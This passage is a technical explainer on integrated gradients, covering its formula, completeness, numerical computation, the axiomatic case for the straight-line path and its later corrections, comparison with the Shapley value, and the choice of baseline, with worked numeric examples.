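# Baseline choice, path dependence and confounding in integrated gradients

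## How integrated gradients works

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model, usually a neural network. It divides the prediction among the parts of the input, showing which pixels of a photograph or words of a sentence pushed the score up and which pushed it down. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) set out the standard form of the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They tried it on networks that recognise objects, grade eye disease from retinal scans, translate text, screen molecules and sort questions by the kind of answer they call for. In the question-sorting network, the method gave high shares to "how many" as a sensible trigger for numeric answers, but also to "charles" as an implausible trigger for yes-or-no answers.

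To produce these shares, the method needs a baseline, which is a second input to compare the first one with, and a path between the two. Changing either the baseline or the path usually changes the shares. The shares also depend on what the model learned from its training data, which may include correlations that are not causal. Most of the disagreement about integrated gradients concerns these three things rather than the arithmetic, which is fairly simple.

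### Functions, features and gradients

A trained model is a function F that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns one number, such as the probability that a photograph shows a camera or the predicted risk that a patient in intensive care will die. Each number in the list is a feature, such as the brightness of one pixel or the patient's age. If a network has many outputs, the user picks one to explain.

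The gradient of F at x is a list of slopes, one per feature. Its i-th entry, ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount and the other features stay fixed. An attribution is the share of the prediction, positive or negative, that a method assigns to one feature. In integrated gradients, the attributions divide up the difference between the output at x and the output at a baseline x′.

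For a linear model such as F = 3x₁ + 2x₂ the gradient is enough. The slopes are the coefficients 3 and 2, and coefficient times value gives exactly what each feature added. It is tempting to do the same with a deep network, and Sundararajan and colleagues use a function of one variable to show what goes wrong:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. So f rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, entirely because of the change in x. But the slope at x = 2 is 0, so using the gradient there gives x an attribution of 0. Integrated gradients instead averages the slope between 0 and 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution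 of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

This flattening is called saturation, and it is common in real networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, measured it in a 22-layer image classifier. They scaled thirty random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, from black to full brightness and recorded the winning label's score along the way. Every curve flattened, most of them at about a fifth of full brightness. The raw scores, which the network's last step converts into probabilities, flattened too.

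For example, the network labelled one of their photographs "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the label stayed the same and the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the prediction did not depend on those pixels. They guess that this happens because an important feature has a steep gradient early in training, which flattens only once the network has learned the feature well.

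### The formula

The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The first factor, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value. If the two are equal, the feature's attribution is zero, however the model uses it. The point x′ + α(x − x′) lies on the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). If the input is a photograph and the baseline is a black image, the points in between are darker copies of the photograph. The integral is taken over the slope of the model's output with respect to feature i along this line. Because α runs from 0 to 1, the integral equals the average slope. The attribution is therefore the feature's difference from its baseline multiplied by the average slope.

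The formula is older than deep learning and is known in economics as the Aumann-Shapley rule of 1974, which divides the cost of a joint project among the people who use it.

A product of two features is a good example because neither feature has any effect when the other is zero. Let F = x₁ × x₂, with input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0). The line from the baseline to the input consists of the points (2α, 3α).

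- For x₁, the slope ∂F/∂x₁ equals x₂, which is 3α on the line. Its average is 3/2, and x₁ has moved by 2, so the attribution is 3.
- For x₂, the slope ∂F/∂x₂ equals x₁, which is 2α on the line. Its average is 1, and x₂ has moved by 3, so the attribution is again 3.

The two attributions add up to 6, which equals F(2, 3) − F(0, 0). Multiplying each feature by its gradient at the input would have given 6 and 6, a total of 12, which is twice the output.

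### Completeness

That the shares add up is no accident of the example. Completeness is the property that the attributions sum to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline:

IG₁ + … + IGₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

The proof takes a few lines, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, write it out as follows. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the model's output at the point α of the line, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). As α grows, every feature moves at once, feature i at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The chain rule then gives the rate of change of the output as a sum over features:

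g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

We integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). On the right, the integral of a finite sum is the sum of the integrals, and the i-th integral is IGᵢ. The attributions IGᵢ therefore sum to F(x) − F(x′), as claimed.

The proof needs F to be smooth enough, and ReLU networks have kinks. The 2017 paper requires F to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives a stricter condition that still allows kinks. There must be a limit to how steep F can get, and F must be differentiable at almost every point on the line. The line can therefore cross a few kinks, but it cannot run along one. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂, so the slopes in the formula do not exist anywhere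 on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

Completeness is most useful when the score's numeric value is meaningful. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums from a person's credit record. The attributions are in the same units as the premium and sum to the difference between the person's premium and the baseline premium. If the output at the baseline is close to zero, as it is for a black image in many classifiers, the attributions sum to approximately the score itself.

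### Computing the attributions

For most networks nobody can solve the integral with pen and paper, so software replaces it by a sum over m points on the line:

1. Choose a baseline x′ and a number of steps m.
2. For k = 1, 2, …, m, compute the gradient of F at the point x′ + (k/m)(x − x′).
3. Average the m gradients, feature by feature.
4. Multiply each average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
5. Add up the results and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If the two are far apart, increase m and start again.

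Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5%, though for their translation network, which is highly nonlinear, they used 100 to 1,000. On the product example the procedure gives these figures:

| Steps | Attribution of each feature | Sum | Excess over the true 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 12.00 | 100% |
| 20 | 3.15 | 6.30 | 5% |
| 100 | 3.03 | 6.06 | 1% |
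| 300 | 3.01 | 6.02 | 0.3% |

Better rules for placing the points reach the same accuracy with fewer of them. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a classical numerical integration method, picks m points and weights that give the exact integral of any polynomial up to degree 2m − 1. In the product example, the gradient grows linearly with α, so a single point at α = 1/2 is enough. The gradient there is (1.5, 1), and multiplying it by (2, 3) gives attributions of 3 and 3. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the method's documentation page in a PyTorch library, lists this rule as the default, with 50 steps. It also lists an all-zero baseline for users who do not supply one, so they can run the method without thinking about the baseline.

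How many steps a network needs depends on how much its slopes vary along the line. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applies the same kind of integral to internal routes through an image network. Over 1,012 images with a black baseline, the error was negligible at 64 steps. Two networks that predict a property of porous crystals, tested in *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026), needed more steps. Between 96% and 99% of cases met the completeness check to within 5% at 256 steps, and more than 99% did at 512. A calculation on a language model in *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its 128 baselines and 2,048 for the other five. The 2017 advice is a starting point and is not guaranteed to be enough for a given network.

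Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid the approximation altogether in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. They built a network for graph data, such as molecules, using only polynomial operations. With L nonlinear blocks, the slope along the line is a polynomial of degree at most 2ᴸ − 1, so 2ᴸ⁻¹ Gauss-Legendre points give the exact answer. A network with three blocks, for example, needs four points. The method requires using their kind of network.

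Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to compute integrated gradients exactly for ordinary ReLU networks. These networks are piecewise linear, so the line from baseline to input divides into segments on which the gradient is constant. Their method finds the breakpoints, takes one gradient per segment, weights it by the segment's length, and adds the results to get the integral.

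Sotoudeh and Thakur used their exact values to test the completeness check. For every test image on three small image classifiers, they followed the 2017 paper's recommendation and chose enough steps for the attributions to add up to the expected total. The individual attributions were still off by 25% to 45% on average. The check covers only the total, and errors in different features can cancel. For F = x₁² − x₂² with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), a single step using the gradient at the input gives attributions of 2 and −2. These sum to the correct total of 0, but the true attributions are 1 and −1. Sotoudeh and Thakur had used a crude sum that takes the slope at the start of each interval. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the slopes at the two ends, was more accurate with fewer points. A failed check proves that something is wrong, but the individual attributions can be inaccurate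 even when the check passes, so it makes sense to double the number of steps and see whether they change.

The check also cannot show whether the baseline was a good one, however many steps are used. The proof of completeness uses no property of x′, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) notes that the theorem holds for any baseline. In the product example, if the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (2, 0), only x₂ changes on the way to (2, 3), and the attributions become 0 and 6 instead of 3 and 3. They still sum to 6, which equals F(2, 3) − F(2, 0), so both calculations pass exactly. A black image, a grey one or random noise would also pass, given enough steps.

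### The other axioms

Completeness is one of several axioms, meaning properties that one might demand of any attribution method. Integrated gradients satisfies the following as well.

- Sensitivity(a): if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution.
- Dummy, also known as sensitivity(b): a feature that the model's function ignores gets zero.
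- Linearity: the attributions of a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however different they are inside.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

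The plain gradient violates sensitivity(a), as the example of the flat function f showed. Integrated gradients satisfies it because every unchanged feature gets zero, so the one that changed must get the whole difference in output. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that completeness alone would not guarantee this, since some other methods can give credit to features that are the same in both inputs.

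Implementation invariance is the least obvious of the five axioms. The networks ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) are wired differently but give the same output for every input. At the input (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), both return 1, and integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both cases. A short Captum code example reproduces these numbers for the first network. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards layer by layer, give different attributions for the two networks. Sundararajan and colleagues also argue that axioms of this kind single out the straight line among all possible paths, but later authors have had to qualify this claim.

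### Confounders and suppressors

All these axioms concern the function F and how to divide up its output. An algorithm trained F by adjusting it until it predicted a target quantity from the features in a set of examples. Training favors whatever improves the prediction, and a feature can do that without causing the target or even being related to it.

A confounder is a common cause of an input feature and the target, which makes the two correlate although neither causes the other. For example, warm weather raises both ice-cream sales and the number of burglaries. A confounded feature is an input feature that predicts the target only because of a confounder. A model that predicts burglaries from ice-cream sales relies on a confounded feature, and it will do badly in a town where shops sell ice cream all year round. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024)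 cites a case from image recognition in which a watermark on the pictures was a confounded feature.

A suppressor is a feature unrelated to the target that helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood-sugar test for diabetes. In their simplified formula, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 for every gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. Ignoring noise, a reading of 125 could come from a patient without diabetes who ate 100 grams of carbohydrate or a patient with diabetes who ate nothing. For a given reading, a good model therefore has to lower its estimate of diabetes risk as carbohydrate intake rises, even though breakfast is unrelated to diabetes in this example.

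*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) compares confounders and suppressors using causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. A confounder has arrows to both the feature and the target. A suppressor and the target both have arrows to the same third variable, here the blood-sugar reading. Without that reading, the carbohydrate would not help predict diabetes.

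Integrated gradients has no access to such a diagram. It uses only F, the input and the baseline, so if F responds to ice-cream sales or to breakfast, those features will generally get credit or blame. An attribution therefore depends on three choices: the baseline, the path, and the data used to train the model. The formula settles only the path, by taking the straight line. People often overlook the data because they tend to receive the model already trained. Yet Haufe and colleagues point out that the same weights can mean different things depending on the data. Suppose a model has learned F = x₁ + x₂. In one data set, x₁ and x₂ are independent, and each carries its own information about the target. In another, x₁ is the target minus some disturbance and x₂ is that disturbance, so adding the two removes it. At the input (2, 3) with baseline (0, 0), the attributions are 2 and 3 in both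 cases, even though x₂ has no relation to the target in the second.

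## The view that the axioms single out the straight line

Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, but any other curve between the two points would also produce attributions, usually different ones. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by arguing that experiments cannot separate good attribution methods from bad ones, that the method should therefore follow from axioms, and that reasonable axioms leave only the straight line. Their argument for using axioms is fairly strong, but the proof that the axioms leave only one path had gaps. Later authors closed the gaps with extra assumptions, some of which are open to dispute.

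### Why axioms?

A natural way to test an attribution method is to scramble the brightness of the pixels with the highest attributions and see how far the model's score falls. If the method has found the pixels that matter, the score should fall a lot. Sundararajan and colleagues object that a scrambled photograph may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score could fall for that reason alone. They worry less about linear and logistic models, which are too simple to respond oddly to unfamiliar inputs.

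Another test measures how much of the attribution lies inside a box that people have drawn around the object in a photograph. But the surroundings can also help a network identify the object. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted pixels on a leaf. That could mean that the method attributed the prediction to the wrong pixels, or that the network uses leaves to recognise butterflies.

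They found that in every test they could think of, a strange result could come from the altered input, a badly trained model or the attribution method, and the test did not show which. If a method provably meets certain requirements for every model, it can be ruled out as the cause. Sarpong and Commey make the related point that an axiom is a theorem about the method, so it stays true from one benchmark to the next.

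Axioms are useful for ruling out methods that violate a requirement nearly everyone accepts, but less useful for choosing between methods that meet all such requirements, because that choice depends on axioms that people can reasonably reject.

### From cost sharing to path methods

The axioms come from economics. Suppose F(x) is the cost of meeting the demands x₁, …, xₙ of n customers, and we want to divide that cost among them. Aumann and Shapley's 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games* dealt with games in which each player is negligibly small. According to *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004), Billera, Heath and Raanan turned this theory into a pricing rule. The rule imagines all demands growing in proportion from zero to their full size, and charges each customer the marginal cost of each extra unit at the moment it is added. This is integrated gradients with a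 baseline of zero, since the marginal costs are the gradients and proportional growth follows the straight line from zero to x.

Under the dummy axiom, a customer who adds nothing to the cost pays nothing. The axiom reflects the idea that nobody should subsidise anybody else. Not every price system follows this idea. For example, a post office that charges the same for rural and urban letters makes one group pay for the other. The axiom is harder to give up for attributions, because giving a share to a feature that the model ignores would misrepresent the model.

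Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, gave a direct proof that additive cost-sharing methods are sums of path methods. "Additive" means that when two costs are added, each customer's share of the total is the sum of their shares of the two costs. Friedman had described the sums more exactly in earlier work. Any additive method that satisfies the dummy axiom is a weighted average of path methods, possibly infinitely many.

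A path from x′ to x is a curve γ(t) = (γ₁(t), …, γₙ(t)) with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. The path method for γ gives feature i the attribution

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(t))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(t) dt

where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which feature i moves. On the straight line this speed is always xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so we can take it out of the integral, which leaves the formula for integrated gradients. The proof of completeness carries over to other paths, because the chain rule holds along any smooth curve. Path methods also satisfy linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance, since they use nothing but the slopes of F. A path is monotone if no feature ever turns back on its way from the baseline value to the input value.

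Take the product F = x₁ × x₂ again, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3).

- If x₁ changes first, the path runs from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and then to (2, 3). On the first leg x₂ is 0, so the output stays at 0 and x₁ gets nothing. On the second leg only x₂ moves and the output rises to 6, so x₂ gets 6. The attributions are (0, 6).
- If x₂ changes first, the same reasoning gives (6, 0).
- The straight line gives (3, 3).

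All three are complete. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) shows that for a product of two features, the attributions are areas. If we draw x₁ horizontally and x₂ vertically, x₁ gets the part of the rectangle below the path and x₂ gets the part above it. A monotone path can divide the rectangle in any proportion, so completeness allows every split from (0, 6) to (6, 0).

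Paths that turn back can give even more extreme attributions. Lundstrom and colleagues consider one that circles the unit square clockwise n times before following the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The attributions for the product are then 1/2 + n and 1/2 − n. They sum to 1, as they should, but n = 1,000 gives the absurd values 1,000.5 and −999.5.

### The Shapley value as a rival

The Shapley value averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which features can be switched from their baseline values to their input values. With two features there are two orders, which correspond to the two corner paths. For the product, these paths give attributions of (0, 6) and (6, 0), which average to (3, 3), the same as for the straight line.

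Sundararajan and colleagues show that the two methods differ for F = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line (t, 3t), x₁ is always the smaller value, so F has slope 1 in x₁ and 0 in x₂, and integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁. On each corner path, the output stays at 0 until the second feature moves, so that feature receives the whole attribution.

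| Method | x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3) | min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Change x₁ first | (0, 6) | (0, 1) |
| Change x₂ first | (6, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Shapley value | (3, 3) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Integrated gradients | (3, 3) | (1, 0) |

Both answers for the minimum make sense. The first feature limited the output along the whole path, which supports (1, 0). But the output would be 0 if either feature were still at its baseline value, which supports an equal split. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between them "somewhat subjective".

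The two methods are more closely related than the table suggests. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) divide each feature's change into m small steps and treat every step as a separate feature. Each order of switching on the steps then traces a staircase path from baseline to input. As m grows, almost all of these paths stay close to the straight line, and for a smooth model the total Shapley value of a feature's steps approaches its integrated gradients attribution. The two methods therefore differ in whether each feature changes all at once or gradually.

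The straight line also has practical advantages. A 100 by 100 pixel image has 10,000 features, counting one per pixel, and they can be changed from baseline to input in 10,000 factorial orders. Even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, far more than integrated gradients usually needs. The corner paths also pass through images with some pixels from the input and the rest from the baseline, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that this could distort the attributions.

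### The uniqueness claim

Their argument for the straight line has two steps:

1. Path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy axiom, linearity and completeness. For this they cite Friedman's theorem.
2. Integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry.

The symmetry proof goes roughly as follows. Let the baseline be all zeros and the input all ones, and suppose that the path leaves the diagonal. Then there is a stretch where one feature, say x₁, is larger than another, x₂, with the two equal at the start and end. Let a be their shared value at the start. We construct a function that equals (x₁ − a)(x₂ − a) along the stretch and is constant before and after it. Swapping x₁ and x₂ leaves this function unchanged, so symmetry requires equal attributions. But the path runs below the diagonal, so by the area rule x₁ gets a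 smaller attribution than x₂. Any path that leaves the diagonal therefore violates symmetry for some function.

Sundararajan and colleagues noted that if a method may average over several paths, the Shapley value satisfies all the same axioms. The claim was therefore always limited to methods that use a single path.

### What broke it

The symmetry proof uses an input whose features are all equal. The axiom applies only to features that have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. In the running example the input is (2, 3), so the axiom does not apply and the path need not be straight.

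Lerma and Lucas built a path that uses this freedom. It bends by an amount that depends on how far apart the two features are, and it is straight exactly when the axiom applies. From (0, 0) to (2, 3) it follows the curve (t² + t, t² + 2t), and the attributions for the product of the features are 19/6 and 17/6, whereas the straight line gives 3 and 3. For some inputs, such as (1, 3), the curve is not monotone, although they meant it to be.

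In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give a curve that is always monotone. Feature i is at x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)tᵏ, where k = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)². In the running example, x₁ moves as 2t⁴ and x₂ as 3t⁹, which gives attributions of about 1.85 and 4.15. Symmetry permits this split even though it is far from equal.

Lerma and Lucas call their own example artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line, which is still the simplest path. But people have proposed other symmetric paths for practical reasons. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), for instance, proves symmetry for a path that adapts to the model.

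Strengthening the symmetry axiom does little to single out the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried a version that also covers unequal values. It requires that if two features are interchangeable in the model, swapping their values in both the input and the baseline swaps their attributions. One rule that satisfies this version uses the straight line everywhere except from (1, 0) to (2, 1), where the path goes through the corner (2, 0), and from (0, 1) to (1, 2), where the mirror-image path goes through (0, 2).

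The claim about path methods had a different problem. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that Friedman's theorem applies to costs that never fall as demand grows and to cost shares that are never negative. A network's output can fall as a feature grows, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. Once negative shares are allowed, methods that the theorem excluded become possible again.

Their counterexample is the product x₁ × x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), where the output is 0 at both points. The path goes from (0, 0) up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). The output stays at 0 on the first leg, rises to 1 on the second, where only x₁ moves, and falls back to 0 on the third, where only x₂ moves. The attributions are therefore (1, −1). The method satisfies all four axioms, yet it gives x₂ an attribution of −1 even though x₂ has the same value in the baseline and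 the input. On every monotone path, x₂ stays at 0, so the output also stays at 0 and the attributions are (0, 0). An average of monotone path methods therefore cannot produce (1, −1).

How much this counterexample matters depends on what counts as a path method. The 2017 paper describes paths that "monotonically interpolate" between the two points, but its formal definition leaves monotonicity out. If paths must be monotone, the counterexample refutes the claim. If paths may also turn back, the claim could still be true once it allows for averages, but Friedman's theorem does not prove it, and Lundstrom and colleagues leave a version of it as a conjecture. They also point out that such paths arise naturally in attributions to neurons inside the network, because a neuron's activity can rise and then fall as the input moves along a straight line.

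### Repairing the proof

To exclude the detour, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative attribution if the model's output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. This rules out the −1 above. They prove that a method for smooth models satisfies this axiom, completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods.

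Their proof turns the problem back into a cost-sharing problem. They shift and flip the features so that the baseline becomes zero and all movement from it is upwards. Then they add a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases, and apply Friedman's theorem to the sum. Finally, they subtract the linear function, whose attributions follow from completeness and the dummy axiom. They extend the result to ReLU networks, provided the paths do not run along kinks.

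Non-decreasing positivity is a convincing requirement. If no step towards the input could have lowered the output, a negative attribution to any feature is hard to justify. However, the axiom excludes only non-monotone paths. The corner paths, the monotone curve of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn and the Shapley value all satisfy it.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then use affine scale invariance to single out the straight line. Under this axiom, attributions must stay the same when a feature's unit or zero point changes and the model is adjusted to match. For example, converting a model and its temperature inputs from Fahrenheit to Celsius should not change the attributions.

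In the running example, suppose we measure x₁ in units of 2 and x₂ in units of 3, so that x₁ = 2u₁ and x₂ = 3u₂. The input becomes (1, 1) and the model becomes 6u₁u₂. The two features are now interchangeable and have equal values, so symmetry gives each an attribution of 3. If units do not matter, the attributions are also 3 and 3 in the original units. In the same way, one can rescale any input to all ones and its baseline to all zeros, apply symmetry to get the diagonal, and scale back, which turns the diagonal into the straight line. Integrated gradients is therefore the only monotone path method with a single path that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

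Affine scale invariance is a persuasive requirement for temperatures, weights and incomes, whose units are a matter of convention, but less so for the pixels of an image, which all share one scale. The theorem also covers only paths that depend solely on the input and the baseline, which excludes paths that depend on the model.

The weak point is the restriction to a "single path". The Shapley value also satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance, and is excluded only because it averages over many paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the restriction on the grounds that a single path takes less computation. That is a good reason to use integrated gradients on a large image, but not to think that x₂ should get zero attribution in the minimum example.

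### Axioms that exclude the Shapley value

Other results drop the restriction to a single path and use a stronger axiom instead. One such axiom is proportionality, which requires the attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate it with the cube of x₁ + x₂ at the input (5, 1), where the output is 216. Integrated gradients attributes 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, which matches the 5 to 1 ratio of the feature values. The Shapley value gives 170 and 46, which does not.

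They claimed that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies proportionality, linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and affine scale invariance. Their proof also relied on results about cost sharing and had the same gap as the 2017 argument. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap by adding the axiom of non-decreasing positivity. In their version, integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies non-decreasing positivity, linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and proportionality.

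Proportionality is natural when investors pool their money and the return depends only on the total. Someone who invests five times as much should receive five times as much. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible there than in machine learning, and that even investors do not always contribute the same kind of thing.

Sundararajan and Najmi also show that replacing proportionality with demand monotonicity gives a set of axioms that selects the Shapley value with a fixed baseline. Demand monotonicity means that if the model never decreases in some feature, raising that feature's value in the input never lowers its attribution.

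Demand monotonicity sounds at least as reasonable as proportionality, and integrated gradients violates it. For the minimum function with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), x₁ gets the whole output of 2 because it is the smaller input. Raising x₁ to 4 increases the output to 3, but x₂ is now the smaller input, so the attribution of x₁ drops to 0. The Shapley value of x₁ instead rises from 1 to 1.5.

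Another result of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn uses symmetric monotonicity. This axiom compares attributions per unit of change, which are features' attributions divided by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. If the slope of a model F in feature i is nowhere greater than the slope of a model G in feature j, then feature i's attribution per unit under F must not exceed feature j's under G. A feature that does not change must get zero. Among methods for smooth models, again only integrated gradients satisfies symmetric monotonicity together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom.

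A small example shows why the axiom excludes the Shapley value. Let F = x₁³ and G = 3x₁²x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The slope of F in x₁ and the slope of G in x₂ are both 3x₁², so the axiom requires x₁'s attribution under F to equal x₂'s attribution under G. F depends only on x₁, so x₁ gets its whole output of 1. Therefore x₂ must also get 1 under G, whose output is 3, which leaves 2 for x₁. Integrated gradients gives this split, while the Shapley value gives 1.5 to each. The axiom is easiest to accept when features share a unit, as pixels do, and harder to justify when it requires comparing a slope per degree with a slope per kilogram.

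Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's last argument for the uniqueness of integrated gradients begins with how to divide the output of a product of powers, such as x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂, when both features go from 0 to 2. The Shapley value gives each feature half, which they consider naive. Integrated gradients divides the output in proportion to the exponents, 100 to 1. It is the only method that does this for every such product and whose attributions for a smooth model are the limit of those for the model's Taylor polynomials. This result is a helpful description of what the method does, but it is a weak argument because anyone who accepts the rule for exponents has already accepted most of the conclusion.

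The later theorems are sound, and they show exactly what a user of integrated gradients is committed to, but not that everyone should make that commitment. Sarpong and Commey say that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn agree that there is probably no single best method, and mention that in cost sharing no method can have every desirable property. Even completeness and linearity, which almost everyone accepts, together limit what attributions can show about a model's behaviour.

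### Kinks and jumps

The theorems apply only where the integral exists. Lerma and Lucas point out that the 2017 condition, that the model be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, is not enough. The Cantor staircase rises continuously from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope would give an attribution of 0 even though the function's value increases by 1. ReLU networks avoid this problem because their slopes are bounded.

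The formula is still undefined when the path runs along a kink, as the straight line does for max(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Software usually returns attributions anyway, because most libraries set the slope of ReLU at zero to zero. Symmetry would require 1/2 and 1/2, but writing the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives (0, 1), and writing it as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives (1, 0). Both expressions define the same function, so in this corner case the computed attributions violate implementation invariance as well as symmetry. Replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, gives 1/2 and 1/2 however close the approximation is.

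Attributions can also jump when the input barely moves. Lundstrom and colleagues use the function |x₁ − x₂| with baseline (0, 0). At the input (1, 1.01), the output is 0.01 and the attributions are −1 and 1.01. At (1, 0.99), the output is still 0.01, but the attributions are 1 and −0.99. Both attributions change sign because the straight line from the baseline now runs on the other side of the kink at x₁ = x₂. Each attribution still jumps by about 2 however close the two inputs are to each other. The Shapley value changes only from (0, 0.01) to (0.01, 0).

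For models without kinks, Lundstrom and colleagues prove a limit on how much an attribution can change when the input moves. If the slope in feature i never exceeds M in size, the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and feature i has a range of width w, then moving the input by a distance d changes the attribution of feature i by at most (M + wL/2) × d. This limit is too large to be of much use when L is very large, as it is for a close approximation to a ReLU network. None of the axioms used to justify the straight line requires attributions to change smoothly with the input, so a user who needs stable attributions has to check for this separately.

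### The baseline stays open

All of these theorems assume a given baseline. Moving it from (0, 0) to (2, 0) in the running example changes the attributions as much as switching to a corner path does, and integrated gradients satisfies the axioms with either baseline. The axioms also don't determine whether to use one baseline or many. Lundstrom and colleagues show that linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance also hold for expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines. Completeness holds if F(x′) is replaced by the average output over the baselines.

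This gap did not arise in cost sharing, where zero is the obvious starting point because customers who demand nothing cost nothing. Photographs and medical records have no such obvious starting point.

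## The view that the baseline states the question being asked

People who explain predictions on photographs or medical records have to choose where the path starts, and they justify their choices in two ways. Some argue that the right baseline is an input that contains no information. Others argue that an attribution explains why the model gave one output rather than another, and that choosing a baseline means choosing the output to compare against. On the second view, two people can use different baselines and get different attributions without either being wrong, because they are asking different questions.

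### A baseline that means "no information"

Sundararajan and colleagues take the first view. They start from how people assign blame, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause. They argue that most networks have a natural baseline, an input that can represent this absence because the network's prediction for it is neutral. In object recognition, this is the black image. They recommend checking that the baseline's score is close to zero.

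They also explain why a baseline needs more than a low score. Tiny, carefully designed changes to a photograph of a microscope can produce an image whose score for "elephant" is zero. If that image were the baseline for a photograph of an elephant, the attributions would partly reflect the doctored microscope. They therefore want the baseline to convey "a complete absence of signal".

A zero score at the baseline does little to determine the attributions, as the product F = x₁ × x₂ shows. With input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0), the attributions were 3 and 3. The output is also 0 at the baseline (1, 0), and the line from there to the input consists of the points (1 + α, 3α).

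- For x₁, the slope is x₂ = 3α, which averages 3/2. The feature has moved by 1, so its attribution is 1.5.
- For x₂, the slope is x₁ = 1 + α, which also averages 3/2. The feature has moved by 3, so its attribution is 4.5.

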